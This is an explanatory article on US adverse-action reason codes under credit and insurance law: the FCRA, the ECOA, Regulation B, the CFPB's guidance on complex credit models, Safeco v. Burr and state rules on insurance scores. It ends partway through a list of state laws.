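# Adverse-action reason codes in US credit and insurance law, and how far they can explain AI-driven decisions

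## Why US lenders and insurers must give reasons

In US credit and insurance law, an adverse action is a refusal of credit or insurance, or a change to worse terms, that legally requires the lender or insurer to send the person affected a written notice, called an adverse action notice. Two federal statutes impose this duty. The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) of 1970 applies mainly when a lender or insurer relied on a person's credit record. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) of 1974, which Congress amended in 1976, applies to credit decisions whatever information the lender used. Lenders and insurers typically state their reasons in a few short standard phrases, known in the trade as reason codes, often with numbers beside them.

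The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that now writes the detailed rules under the ECOA, publishes sample notices for lenders to copy. In one of them, from the CFPB's *Appendix C to Part 1002*, the lender explains that the application did not earn enough points in its scoring system, and lists four reasons why the applicant scored poorly compared with others:

- insufficient bank references (too few banks could vouch for the applicant)
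- type of occupation
- insufficient credit experience (a short record of borrowing)
- number of recent inquiries on credit bureau report (how often other businesses had lately asked for the applicant's file)

The ECOA entitles a refused applicant to the main reasons for the decision, which the regulation calls the principal reasons, so the notice lists them. Below the list, the lender names the credit bureau that supplied a report and explains that the applicant can get a free copy within 60 days and dispute any errors. It adds that the bureau played no part in the decision and cannot explain it, so the bureau handles only questions about the data and the lender answers those about the refusal. If the lender also used a credit score from the bureau, it gives the score, its date, the range of possible scores and the key factors, which are the items that most lowered the score. The notice ends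 by stating that the ECOA forbids discrimination and giving the address of the agency that enforces it.

### Reports, scores and cut-offs

A consumer report is a report on a person that a consumer reporting agency, such as a credit bureau, supplies to lenders, insurers and other businesses. According to the Congressional Research Service (2007), a bureau's file may hold the person's income and employment, types of past credit and full payment history, current debts, and public records such as bankruptcies, tax liens, lawsuits and convictions. The file also shows which subscribers have requested it before, and the sample letter calls these requests "inquiries".

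A credit score is a number that a statistical model computes from information about a person to predict how likely they are to default, or fail to repay. The simplest scoring model is a scorecard, which gives points for each characteristic of an applicant and adds them up. The lender refuses applicants whose total is below a cut-off. In an invented example, a lender might score a dozen characteristics, giving 30 points for ten years at one address and 10 for a single year, and 50 points for a long record of repaid loans and 15 for a short one. If the cut-off is 200, an applicant with 185 points gets a refusal letter.

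Large lenders were adopting scorecards quickly by the mid-1970s. The Ford White House's file on the ECOA amendments, *H.R. 6516* (1976), includes a Senate Banking Committee report on scorecards that used eight to twelve characteristics, with points based on the records of earlier customers. The committee printed one large retailer's results for spring 1974. Among customers who scored 180 to 189, 10.23 percent of the money owed was two to eight months late, compared with 2.02 percent among those who scored 330 or more. The retailer wrote off 6.85 percent of balances a year in the lowest band and 0.91 percent in the highest. Losses fell gradually from band to band, so there was no natural cut-off and the retailer had to choose one. Some committee members disliked the whole approach because it judged applicants by the records of similar people before them, but the majority thought a carefully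 built scorecard was fairer than a loan officer's impressions.

A learned model is one that a lender fits to data by machine learning, such as a neural network or boosted decision trees (many small trees of yes-or-no questions, each built to correct the errors of those before it). Scorecards also come from data, but a learned model's score, unlike a scorecard's, need not be a sum of separate points. Lenders have long relied on scorecards and other simple algorithms, and Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) note in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that some have recently moved to these more complex models.

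### How the duty arose

Congress regulated the bureaus first, enacting the FCRA on October 26, 1970. According to the statement of purpose in the U.S. Code, bureaus should meet the needs of commerce for "consumer credit, personnel, insurance, and other information" in a way that is fair to the consumer, with regard to confidentiality, accuracy and relevance. The statute therefore covered insurance from the start. A lender or insurer that turned someone down because of a consumer report had to tell that person so and give the bureau's name and address, but it did not have to give a reason.

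In a 1975 statement reprinted in the White House file, Representative Leonor Sullivan said that many people who had lost out because of a credit report checked their record at the bureau and found nothing that seemed bad. They had a right to see the record, but the lender had not told them what in it had counted against them.

The ECOA arose from a different grievance, lenders' treatment of women, especially married women. The National Commission on Consumer Finance held hearings on the subject in May 1972. Sullivan, who sat on the commission, believed that no state then had a law against credit discrimination by sex or marital status. Congress passed the ECOA in October 1974 as a Senate rider to a bank deposit insurance bill. The act took effect a year later and covered only discrimination by sex or marital status.

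The duty to give reasons began in Regulation B, the rules the Federal Reserve Board wrote for this first version of the act. A New York Fed circular (1976) shows that the regulation already had a sample statement of reasons for lenders to use when they denied or terminated credit, and that the Board was proposing to extend it to every adverse action. Sullivan wanted the duty in the statute itself, so that nobody could challenge the Board's power to require it. Her amendment failed in the House committee on an 18–18 tie.

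The Senate then put the duty into its own version of the bill. The Senate committee would have accepted a "concise indication" of the applicant's deficiencies, but negotiators from the two chambers tightened the wording to require "the specific reasons for the adverse action taken." The House approved that text 384 to 3 on March 9, 1976, according to Voteview's *94th Congress > House > Vote 677*, and Ford signed it two weeks later. The U.S. Congress' *Equal Credit Opportunity Act Amendments of 1976* also extended the ban on discrimination to race, color, religion, national origin, age and income from public assistance, among other grounds, and gave lenders twelve months to prepare.

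Before Congress required lenders to give reasons, the Senate committee found, few would tell applicants anything beyond the fact of the refusal. No law obliged them to, and an explanation took effort and risked embarrassment. The committee kept the new burden light by accepting a short checklist instead of a long personal letter. It printed some examples from witnesses, with lines such as "time in residence" and "too many other credit obligations at this time." Modern notices use much the same short phrases, and Congress accepted that brevity from the beginning.

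The last requirement, disclosure of the credit score, came in 2010, when the Dodd-Frank Act, the main US financial reform after the 2008 crisis, amended the FCRA. Anyone who uses a credit score in taking an adverse action must disclose the score and its key factors. The requirement took effect on July 21, 2011, and the Federal Reserve Board's *Equal Credit Opportunity* (2011) revised the sample letters to match. Some lenders asked to send a single list when the key factors and the reasons for refusal were the same, but the Board refused. Income, employment or residence can lead a lender to reject an application without affecting the credit score, and the Board thought applicants would find it clearer to see separately what lowered their score and why they were refused the loan.

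The ECOA covers credit, so an insurer's federal duty comes only from the FCRA. Ammermann (2013) explains in *Adverse Action Notice Requirements Under the ECOA and the FCRA* that the FCRA's definition of adverse action includes refusing or canceling a policy, raising its price and reducing its coverage.

### What the reasons are for

The Senate committee tied the requirement to give reasons first of all to the ban on discrimination. It argued that a lender who may have to explain a decision is "much less likely to rest it on improper grounds." The Department of Health, Education, and Welfare, advising the White House to approve the bill, similarly argued that lenders who must explain their standards have an incentive to use only relevant ones. Both argued from incentives and offered no figures. But a lender that turned someone down because of race could tick "length of residence" and send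 the letter. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that a notice can discourage discrimination only if it faithfully represents the grounds of the decision.

They also point out that the mechanism works mainly against disparate treatment, treating a person worse because of a protected characteristic. A notice can be truthful even when it cites a rule that is neutral on its face but shuts out far more of one group than another. In 1976 the committee expected courts to look at such effects as well as motives. A 2026 rule removed this effects test from Regulation B but kept the notice duty and the ban on disparate treatment, which is the kind of discrimination the notice is best suited to deter.

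The committee also hoped that giving reasons would educate applicants. Those who had heard only that they did not meet a lender's standards would now learn the specific reason, such as a recent job change, a short time in the area, or too much existing debt. In one of the letters the committee reprinted, from 1974, the company refused an applicant over length of residence, explained that people who miss this requirement at one time may qualify later, and invited the applicant to reapply when circumstances had changed. To educate applicants, a reason must be understandable as well as true, and ideally it should be something they can act on.

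Reasons also let applicants correct wrong or incomplete information that a lender may have relied on. The Department of Health, Education, and Welfare thought the FCRA was incomplete without them, because the right to inspect a bureau's file is more useful to someone who knows what to look for. Sullivan made the same complaint. The committee had some evidence that reasons helped, though only from lenders that had volunteered them. Applicants often, it seems, corrected or added to their applications, and the lender changed its mind and made a profitable loan it would otherwise have lost. Ammermann says the FCRA's part of the modern notice serves the same purpose by alerting consumers to negative information so that they can correct it if it is wrong.

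One list has to serve all of these aims, and a reason that serves one may not serve another. An applicant can hardly change "type of occupation", a reason in the sample letter, to get a credit card, and will seldom find an error there. But a lender might well prefer not to admit to using it, which is a good reason to require disclosure. "Number of recent inquiries" has little bearing on prejudice, but the applicant can check each inquiry in the bureau's file and hold off on new applications until the inquiries are no longer recent.

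### Models that add points and models that do not

The practice of listing reasons developed with scorecards, which add up points for each of an applicant's characteristics. To explain a refusal, the lender only has to choose a baseline for comparison and list the largest shortfalls. Many current models do not simply add points. In a learned model, six recent inquiries may matter a great deal for a person with one year of credit history and hardly at all for a person with twenty, so there is no fixed number of points for inquiries. The lender has to work out the reasons by a separate calculation, and two reasonable calculations can produce different lists for the same refusal. The CFPB stated in 2022 that the duty to give accurate reasons applies in full to complex algorithms. It withdrew that guidance in 2025, but Shanklin and colleagues note that the statute and the official interpretation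 of Regulation B have not changed. A lender must still accurately describe the factors it "actually considered or scored," even when its model does not score them separately.

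## What a credit refusal notice must say

Section 1002.9 of Regulation B sets the federal rules for credit notices, but only two of its sentences cover what the reasons must say. Most of the practical detail is in the CFPB's official interpretation, *Comment for 1002.9*, which goes through the section paragraph by paragraph and gives examples.

### Deadlines and reasons on request

A lender must notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days after the application is complete, which is when the lender has all the information it normally considers. It must also give notice within 30 days after closing an existing account or worsening its terms, unless the change affects all or nearly all accounts of that class. If the lender makes a counteroffer, such as a smaller loan, and the applicant does not accept it, the limit is 90 days. A lender that combined the counteroffer with a full adverse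 action notice need not send another notice.

The duty to send a notice can begin before anyone fills in a formal application. If someone asks a bank whether they would qualify for a mortgage, and the bank explains what it could offer and how to apply, it has answered an inquiry and owes no notice. But if the bank looks at the person's record and replies that it would not approve a mortgage because of a bankruptcy, it has refused an application and must send a notice. A person who expressly withdraws an application gets no notice.

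Lenders could cite "incomplete application" for almost any refusal, so the interpretation restricts its use. A lender may give that reason only if the applicant could supply the missing information and the lender cannot decide without it. If the lender has enough information to decide and refuses, it must give the actual reasons.

The ECOA lets a lender either give its reasons in the first letter or tell applicants that they have a right to them, as the Federal Reserve Board explained when it revised the sample letters in 2011. If the lender chooses the second option, the applicant has 60 days to ask for the reasons, and the lender then has 30 days to answer. An applicant could wait up to about four months after completing an application to learn why the lender refused it, and an applicant who never asks will not find out.

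### What counts as a reason

Regulation B requires the reasons to be "specific" and to indicate the principal ones. A lender can't just say that it refused the applicant because of its "internal standards or policies", or that the applicant failed to achieve a qualifying score. Both are true of nearly everyone a lender refuses. An applicant could miss the qualifying score because of an old bankruptcy or a new job, so knowing only that they missed it gives them nothing to check or correct. A lender may still mention the shortfall in points, as the CFPB's sample letter does, if it also lists the factors behind it.

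Neither the statute nor the regulation sets the number of reasons a lender must give, so a lender with one decisive reason can list only that one. A typical notice has four lines for reasons because of a remark in the interpretation that more than four are "not likely to be helpful to the applicant".

The reasons must accurately describe what the lender considered or scored, so a lender that uses a scoring system can cite only factors that the system scores. It must also list every principal reason for the refusal, even if the applicant may not see how that factor relates to repaying a loan. The CFPB's example is "age of automobile", which the lender must list if points lost for an old car were a main cause of the refusal.

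The ban on omissions is slightly at odds with the advice to stop at four. If six factors each lowered an applicant's score by about the same amount, the lender has to decide which were principal, and the interpretation sets no threshold. It suggests two methods of ranking a scorecard's factors and allows any other that produces substantially similar results.

The lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It may write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". Most people could guess that the period was too short. "Age of automobile" is harder to interpret, since a lender might worry that an old car will break down or that a new one comes with large payments. Guessing is harder still with a learned model, because a factor that lowers one applicant's score can raise another's.

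### When a score, a person and a fixed rule all play a part

Many lenders make the decision in stages, and the reasons must come from the stage that produced the refusal. Take an invented lender that automatically refuses anyone with a bankruptcy in the past two years and scores everybody else. It approves applicants with 220 points or more, refuses those below 190, and sends those in between to a loan officer. The officer also looks over some of the high scorers. Four of its applicants might receive reasons as follows:

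- An applicant went bankrupt last year. The lender must name the bankruptcy, because that specific factor triggered the automatic refusal.
- An applicant scores 170. The reasons must be factors that the scorecard scored.
- An applicant scores 230, but the loan officer reads the file and refuses. The reasons must be things the officer reviewed, even if the scorecard had also scored some of them.
- An applicant scores 205, and the officer refuses. The score did not settle the matter, so the reasons must come from both the scorecard and the officer's review, preferably with no more than four in total.

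The last case is the least clear because the lender has to combine points with a person's impressions. The two have no common scale, and the interpretation gives no method for weighing one against the other.

When a person decides alone, the reasons must relate to the factors in the applicant's record that this person "actually reviewed". The lender usually identifies those factors by asking the person, whose account may be incomplete or too flattering. Lenders had trouble giving accurate reasons long before they used machine learning. Scorecards largely solved the problem because anyone can read the points they assign.

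### Two lists for one refusal

If a credit score from a bureau played any part in the refusal, the FCRA requires the lender to give the applicant a separate list of the key factors in that score. The statute defines key factors as all the elements that lowered the particular person's score, "listed in the order of their importance". The notice gives up to four, but if the number of inquiries lowered the score at all, the lender must include it, as a fifth item if it is not among the top four.

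Lenders asked the Board in 2011 to narrow this duty. Some wanted to disclose only factors with a substantial effect on the score. The Board answered that the statute requires disclosure of the top four factors even if their effect was not substantial. Others wanted to omit the score when it was not the main cause of the refusal, or to state that they "may have used" it. The Board rejected both requests. A lender that obtained a score and then refused the applicant must disclose the score unless it played no role in the decision.

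The two lists can differ widely. Suppose an applicant asks a bank for a $25,000 car loan. Her bureau score is 742 on a scale from 300 to 850, which is good. The bank's own scorecard combines that score with her income, her time in her current job and the age of the car, and her result falls below the bank's cut-off.

| | Principal reasons (ECOA) | Key factors (FCRA) |
|---|---|---|
| What the list explains | The bank's refusal | The bureau's score of 742 |
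| Her list | Income insufficient for amount of credit requested; length of employment; age of automobile | Balance high compared with limit on one card; account opened recently; few accounts; one late payment four years ago; number of inquiries |
| How many | No fixed number, but more than four are unlikely to help | Up to four, or five if inquiries are one |
| Order | The regulation sets none | By effect on the score |
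| When she gets it | With the notice, or later if she asks | With the notice |

The key factors and the principal reasons cannot replace each other. The key factors explain her score of 742, which the bureau calculated without considering her income, her job or the car. If she paid off the credit card, her score might rise to 760, but the bank would probably refuse her again. The principal reasons explain the refusal but not the score. Under the CFPB's interpretation, a lender that discloses only that it used a credit report has not given a reason under the ECOA. If it refused credit because the report showed overdue debts, it has to say so.

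A bank that gives reasons only on request can easily mislead an applicant without breaking either law. The Board noted that the lender must send the score and key factors with the first notice even when it holds back the principal reasons. If the bank refused an applicant with a good credit record because of her income, its first letter would list five flaws in that record and not mention her income. She might well take those flaws for the reasons and never request the actual ones.

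The lender is responsible for listing both the principal reasons for the refusal and the key factors that affected the credit score, but it does not have to compute the key factors itself. When a commenter asked whether lenders could pass on a bureau's key factors without checking them, the Board replied that a lender could rely on the bureau, which is in the best position to identify what affected its score. The lender has no outside source for the principal reasons, because only the lender knows why it refused credit.

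### Why the source of the data matters

The ECOA duty is the same wherever the lender found its information, but the FCRA duties depend on the source. For example, lenders now use rental history to assess people with little borrowing on file. PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) reports that an applicant refused after such a review has different rights depending on how the lender got the record. It also covers a November 2026 warning from Federal Reserve Governor Michael Barr. According to the article's summary, the rent and job records that lenders consult can lead to unfair lending by acting as proxies, which are apparently neutral facts that stand in for something else, such as race.

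Suppose a lender refuses three people mainly because each paid rent late:

- For the first, the lender bought the rent history from a consumer reporting agency. The history is a consumer report, so the notice must name the agency and explain the applicant's rights to a free copy and to dispute errors.
- For the second, the lender telephoned the landlord. A landlord describing its own dealings with a tenant is an outside source but not a consumer reporting agency, so a weaker provision applies, section 615(b) of the FCRA. The notice must tell the applicant that they can ask in writing, within 60 days, for the nature of the information.
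- For the third, the lender found the late payments in bank statements that the applicant had supplied, or in the applicant's own account at the same bank. The FCRA requires no notice about them, because it covers information from outside the applicant and the lender's own files.

The ECOA entitles all three to learn that late rent was a principal reason, but their options for correcting a mistake differ greatly. The first can read the record and make the agency investigate it. The second learns roughly what kind of information the lender received and must raise any mistake with the landlord or the lender. The third already has the statements, but the lender's software may have misread them, for example by missing rent paid through a roommate's account. No agency holds a file to correct in that case. As lenders use a wider range of data, more refusals will probably resemble the second and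 third cases, in which the applicant gets little beyond the ECOA reason.

### The CFPB's advice on complex models

Section 1002.9 is much older than machine-learned credit models. Its interpretation covers scoring systems and human judgement but does not mention algorithms that a lender cannot understand. The CFPB addressed such algorithms in two circulars, which are short policy statements for the agencies that enforce consumer finance law.

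The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) concludes that a lender may not use a complex algorithm if that prevents it from giving specific and accurate reasons for a refusal, because the duty to give reasons has no exception for complex models. A lender therefore cannot defend itself by saying that it does not understand its own model.

Lenders with learned models often use post-hoc methods, which work out reasons after the model has been built without changing how it decides. The CFPB noted in a footnote that such explanations only approximate the model, that lenders must be able to validate the approximation, and that this may be impossible for less interpretable models. It did not forbid the methods, but it also did not describe a test or an acceptable error, which a lender with a model of several hundred decision trees would most want to know.

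A year later, in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023), the CFPB said that a lender with a complex model cannot simply tick the nearest item on the checklist of common reasons in its sample forms. Appendix C of Regulation B already provided that ticking the "closest identifiable factor" is not enough if the lender did not use that factor. In the appendix's example, a lender that considers only references from banks should write "insufficient bank references" and not "insufficient credit references". If nothing on the checklist fits, the lender has to change the form, or tick "other" and write in the reason.

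The CFPB then applied this rule to the kinds of data that newer models use. If an algorithm refused someone because of their profession, the reason "insufficient projected income" would likely not be specific enough, even if the lender believed that the profession predicted income. If a lender cut a customer's credit limit because of where they shopped, "purchasing history" would likely be too vague, and the lender would probably have to specify the type of shop, its location or the goods. A similar case arose in 2008, when the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a federal consumer protection agency, sued the credit card company CompuCredit, alleging that it had reduced customers' credit lines for using their cards at places such as pawn shops and night clubs.

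These examples are consistent with the rule that a lender need not explain how or why a factor counted. The lender must name the factor precisely ("purchases at pawn shops") but can leave the applicant to work out why it mattered. The CFPB argued that precise naming is all the more important because an applicant who gets no explanation has only the name to rely on.

### What is binding now

Both circulars were among the 67 guidance documents that the CFPB withdrew in May 2025. The withdrawal changed the law only slightly, because the CFPB had stated in the 2023 circular that circulars impose no legal requirements on outside parties and create no rights enforceable in court.

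The two statutes and Regulation B, including its Appendix C, are binding. They contain the duty to give specific reasons, the exclusion of "failed to achieve a qualifying score" and the ban on ticking the closest factor. The official interpretation has slightly less authority because it is the agency's reading of its own rules. But the ECOA protects lenders that follow it in good faith, so they have strong reason to treat it as part of the rules. The interpretation contains the accuracy requirement, the ban on omitting a principal reason, the remark about four reasons and the treatment of staged decisions, and the CFPB has not withdrawn it.

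In 2025 the agency withdrew its express application of these rules to algorithms. A lender could now argue that "insufficient projected income" adequately describes a refusal based on someone's profession. The applicant would probably have the stronger case, because Appendix C covers the point almost directly. The central conclusion of the 2022 circular also follows from the statute, which makes no exception for any technology. The footnote on post-hoc methods has no such backing. A lender must still describe the factors accurately, but no current federal text on these notices requires it to validate the method it used to find them.

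The CFPB amended Regulation B in April 2026. According to the summary on its *12 CFR Part 1002* page, the agency removed the effects test and declared that the ECOA does not create liability for a neutral rule's unequal effects. It also narrowed the ban on discouraging people from applying and restricted special purpose credit programs, which lenders design for groups that have had trouble getting credit. *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026), a review by GAO, Congress's audit office, identifies the same three subjects. Neither source lists adverse action notices among the changes, and the CFPB still includes notification among the topics the regulation covers.

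The CFPB adopted the rule as proposed after receiving about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026). The law firm notes that intentional discrimination remains unlawful, including the deliberate use of a neutral criterion as a proxy. The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, wrote in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* that the rule guts the agency's fair lending enforcement. The CFPB says it has brought the regulation into line with the statute.

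The rule makes a truthful refusal notice less useful as evidence of discrimination. Suppose a lender refuses many applicants over their rental history and says so in its notices, and the practice shuts out far more Black applicants than white ones. Before July 2026, those notices could have helped to start a case under the effects test. Under the amended regulation, they help only if someone can show that the lender chose rental history in order to exclude Black applicants, and a list of factors is poor evidence of intent.

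The rule took effect on July 21, 2026, but its future is uncertain because the National Fair Housing Alliance and three other plaintiffs sued in federal court in Washington that May. Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), a legal blog, reports that they did not ask the judge to suspend the rule during the case, and that the two sides will file arguments until January 12, 2027. According to the blog, an appeal is likely whoever wins. The challenge concerns the three subjects that the CFPB amended, so the duty to give reasons should survive either way.

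### Who can enforce the duties

Many agencies enforce the ECOA. The CFPB lists itself, state attorneys general and state regulators, the federal banking regulators, the Department of Justice and the FTC among the bodies that enforce consumer finance law. Banks and credit unions with $10 billion or less in assets answer to the banking regulators instead of the CFPB. Applicants can also sue a lender under the ECOA for actual losses, punitive damages of up to $10,000 and legal costs. Private plaintiffs brought both appeals court cases that the CFPB quoted on the purpose of the notice in its 2022 circular, *Fischl v. General Motors Acceptance Corp.* (1983) and *Treadway v. Gateway Chevrolet Oldsmobile* (2004).

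Applicants generally cannot sue over the FCRA notice, because most courts, including a federal appeals court in *Perry v. First National Bank* (2006), have read a 2003 amendment to the statute as letting only government agencies enforce its adverse action section. In the car loan example, the applicant could sue the bank for giving false principal reasons, but if it left out her score and key factors, she could generally only complain to a regulator.

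An applicant's right to sue over the principal reasons is hard to use, because she would first have to suspect that they were wrong. The letter looks the same whether the reasons are right or wrong, and the evidence is in the lender's model and records. Regulators can demand those records, but the CFPB has been reducing its role in fair lending. According to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), the agency told Congress in a spring 2026 report that it had stopped using disparate impact in supervision and enforcement and was looking for direct evidence of intentional discrimination.

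Under the Dodd-Frank Act, the CFPB had planned to collect data on small-business loan applications, including lenders' reasons for denying them. A separate rule of May 2026 dropped denial reasons from that collection, according to the CFPB's summary. Small businesses will still be entitled to reasons, but the agency will not have the national data it could have used to find lenders that give nearly every rejected applicant the same three or four.

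## What an insurer must tell a customer

Federal law requires less of insurers than of lenders, because only the FCRA applies to insurers. An insurer that takes an adverse action because of a consumer report must, like a lender, give the customer details of the agency that supplied the report and explain the rights to get a free copy and to dispute errors. The FTC's guidance for insurers, edited in January 2025, lists only those items. Insurers do not have to give the notice in writing, though many do.

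In a letter to a man who had asked about a refusal of insurance, Isaac (1998), of the FTC's staff, wrote that the FCRA does not require an insurer to give its reasons or to identify the item in the report that counted against the customer. The customer can get the whole file and look for that item, and an insurer may volunteer its reasons. The letter was an informal opinion that did not bind the commission, but it fits the text of the statute. Sullivan's 1975 complaint that people checked their files and found nothing that seemed bad therefore still applies to insurance unless a state has passed its own law, as most have for decisions that rely on credit records.

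### Credit records in insurance prices

A credit-based insurance score is a model's prediction of how likely a person is to make insurance claims, based partly or wholly on their credit history. The Fair Isaac Corporation (FICO) introduced these scores in the early 1990s, according to *Credit-Based Insurance Scores* (2026) from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), the state regulators' association. FICO estimates that in states that allow the scores, about 95 percent of auto insurers and 85 percent of homeowners insurers use them. The models use the same credit files as lenders' models but may weigh the information differently, so a person with a good credit score can have a mediocre insurance score.

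Insurers use the scores in underwriting (deciding whom to cover) and in rating (setting the price). Rejected applicants at least know they were turned down, but a customer charged $1,400 a year has no way to know that a neighbor with the same car and driving record pays $1,000. The notice may be that customer's only sign that credit played any part, so it matters a great deal when the law requires one.

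### *Safeco v. Burr*

The FCRA's definition of adverse action includes an "increase in any charge for" insurance, "existing or applied for". The meaning is clear enough at renewal. But someone asking for a first quote has no earlier price, and the statute does not define what the quote must exceed to count as an increase.

Insurers took two approaches, according to the law firm Simpson Thacher. Some sent no notices to new customers, reasoning that a first price cannot be an increase. Others worked out what each applicant would have paid with a neutral credit score, and sent a notice if the real score had led to a higher price.

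The FTC's staff took a much broader view. In FTC (2000), a staff lawyer answered an insurer that had never considered credit and now planned a discount for people with good credit records. Applicants who missed the discount would pay the ordinary price, which the lawyer also considered an increase because they would have paid less with a better report. She argued that the notice should help these applicants in particular, since their reports might contain errors that they could get corrected.

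The Supreme Court settled the question in *Safeco v. Burr* in June 2007. The ruling covered two disputes, one between Safeco and several customers and the other between GEICO and an applicant, Ajene Edo. The customers had sued in 2001 and 2002, before Congress passed the amendment that most courts have read as ending private suits over this notice.

Safeco had sent no notices to new customers. The Court held that this was a mistake, because a first-time price can be an increase, but it also narrowed the duty considerably. *Edo v. GEICO General Ins* (2008), in which the Ninth Circuit applied the decision, explains that an insurer owes a notice only if its use of the credit report was a necessary condition of the higher price. That price is compared with the one the applicant would have received if the company had not taken credit into account.

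Brooks (2007) quotes the Court's explanation that Congress probably cared about the practical question "whether the consumer's rate actually suffered". GEICO won on that test because it had offered Edo the price he would have received if it had ignored his credit. The Court also rejected Edo's argument that GEICO had in effect refused him by steering him to one of its companies when another sold cheaper policies.

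Safeco avoided liability for a different reason. The Court agreed with the customers that a "willful" violation, for which the FCRA allows damages without proof of loss, includes reckless disregard of the law. But it found that Safeco's misreading of the statute was not reckless, as the Ninth Circuit noted in *Spano v. Safeco Corp* (2008).

The federal government and the FTC had urged the Court to require a notice whenever a more favorable report would have lowered the price. The justices worried about the number of notices. At oral argument, according to PropertyCasualty360's *Top Court Grills Credit Score Challengers* (2007), Justice Stephen Breyer said that perhaps 99 percent of consumers have less than a perfect credit rating, and that the customers' reading of the law would mean tens of millions of notices. An insurance industry lobbyist quoted in ThinkAdvisor's *Supreme Court Backs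 Insurers In Credit Scoring Case* (2007) welcomed the ruling because it would stop the notices from becoming "junk mail".

The FTC still tells insurers to send a notice even if the report played only a small part in the decision. This is consistent with the ruling as long as the report changed the outcome. For example, if a driver's price is high mostly because of inexperience but a weak credit record adds $15, the insurer owes a notice. No notice is owed if the price is no higher than it would have been had the insurer ignored credit.

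### Who gets a notice and who does not

Suppose an auto insurer sorts customers into five groups by insurance score. The customers below have identical cars, addresses and driving records, and the insurer would charge each of them $1,100 if it ignored credit. The last column applies Washington State law. According to a summary by the state legislature, adverse actions under that law include charging a customer more than the insurer would have charged if the customer's credit history or insurance score had been more favorable.

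| Customer's credit | Yearly premium | Notice under *Safeco* | Notice in Washington |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | $800 | No | No |
| Above average | $900 | No | Yes |
| Average | $1,000 | No | Yes |
| Below average | $1,100 | No | Yes |
| Worst | $1,350 | Yes | Yes |

The customer with below-average credit pays $300 more than the one with the best credit, but federal law does not require the insurer to tell her so because, like Edo, she pays what she would have paid if the insurer had ignored her credit. If her record belongs in the best group but a bureau has mixed another person's unpaid debts into her file, the error costs her $300 a year. The FTC's staff wrote its letter with people like her in mind, but the Court's test does not entitle them to notice.

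Who is owed a notice also depends on the $1,100 figure, which comes from the insurer. The higher the figure, the fewer people are owed one. If the insurer charged $1,000 when it ignored credit, the below-average customer would get a notice. The Center for Economic Justice, a consumer advocacy group, pointed to this problem in its *Review of NCOIL Insurance Scoring Model* (2009). It noted that an insurer can raise its basic prices and then offer discounts for good credit, and that it is not clear what "neutral" credit would mean in that case.

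Breyer's worry about volume is fair, but it's strongest against a notice with so little information. The federal notice gives neither the reasons nor the amount at stake, so a customer who pays $15 extra gets the same letter as one who pays $500. If four customers in five received that letter, most would probably throw it away. A letter that showed the dollar difference would let them judge whether to check their files.

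At renewal, the Court explained, the insurer instead compares the new price with the customer's previous one. A customer who got a notice with the first policy therefore does not get another each year if the price stays the same.

### Why the score itself stays private

Since 2011 a lender that uses a credit score in refusing someone has had to disclose the number and its key factors. The U.S. Code provision that requires this applies to any person, including an insurer, who takes an adverse action because of a consumer report. But it covers only credit scores as the Code defines them, which are values from a statistical tool "used by a person who makes or arranges a loan" to predict credit behavior such as default.

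An insurance score predicts claims, and insurers use it to price policies. Consumer advocates asked the Federal Reserve Board in 2011 to treat it as a credit score. The Board replied that insurance scores "are not credit scores by definition", so insurers do not have to disclose them. It said the same of scores that predict whether someone is using a false identity. The Board's reading closely follows the statute's wording, and only Congress could easily change the result.

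The position seems to be different for an insurer that bases its prices on an ordinary lending score, because that score meets the definition. When the insurer uses a specialized score, the federal notice includes neither the score nor what lowered it. The hypothetical customer in the worst group would learn that her credit report raised her premium and which bureau supplied the report, but she would have to work out the rest from her file.

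### The NCOIL model act

The National Council of Insurance Legislators (NCOIL), an organization of state lawmakers who deal with insurance, wrote a model law that any state can adopt to fill part of this gap. The *Model Act Regarding Use of Credit Information in Personal Insurance* (2002) covers auto, homeowners and similar personal policies. NCOIL has renewed it several times, most recently on November 15, 2025.

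Under the model act, an insurer that takes an adverse action because of credit information must send the federal notice and explain its reasons. The explanation must be clear and specific enough for a person to identify the basis of the decision, and must describe "up to four factors that were the primary influences". The act rules out general phrases such as "poor credit history", "poor credit rating" and "poor insurance score". Regulation B similarly bars a lender from merely citing a failure to reach the qualifying score.

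The next sentence of the act weakens this considerably, because standardized explanations from credit bureaus and other vendors automatically comply. A lender that ticks the nearest phrase on a checklist can violate Regulation B if the phrase does not describe what it used, but an insurer complies with the model act by copying the vendor's phrase. A practical argument for the exemption is that many insurers buy their scores, and the vendor knows better than they do what lowered a particular customer's score. But the exemption also makes the vendor's wording the standard, however vague it is.

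The act gives a customer three ways to respond to the reasons. If a dispute under the FCRA shows that the credit record was wrong, the insurer must recalculate the price within 30 days of learning the result and refund up to twelve months of overpayment. A customer can also ask for an exception if a divorce, a serious illness, a death in the family, identity theft or another listed event damaged the record. At each yearly renewal, a customer can request a new price based on a current report. This is worth doing if the customer's credit has improved a lot, because the insurer may otherwise go as long as 36 months without updating the score.

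All insurers that use credit must disclose at the time of application that they may check it. For the below-average customer in the table, that disclosure might be the only mention of credit she sees. The model act copies its definition of adverse action almost word for word from the FCRA, so if a court reads the two alike, the insurer would not have to send her a notice under the state law either, and so would not have to give her reasons.

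### How the states differ

The model spread quickly. Insurance Journal's *Most States Opt for Limited Regulation of Insurance Scoring* (2003) reports that 19 states passed laws on insurance scores in 2003 alone, and that 13 of them followed the model. By 2010, 26 states had adopted all or part of the model and four had banned the scores, according to a presentation to the Casualty Actuarial Society (2010).

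NAIC's *Use of Credit Reports/Scoring in Underwriting* (2025), a chart of state laws, shows how much the rules still vary:

- Arkansas, Delaware and Florida require up to four reasons. Delaware also has the ban on phrases like "poor credit history". Florida makes the insurer supply a copy of the credit report itself, so the customer does not have to order one.
- Washington requires the significant factors in the credit history or score that led to the adverse action, and owes them to many more people because of its broader definition.
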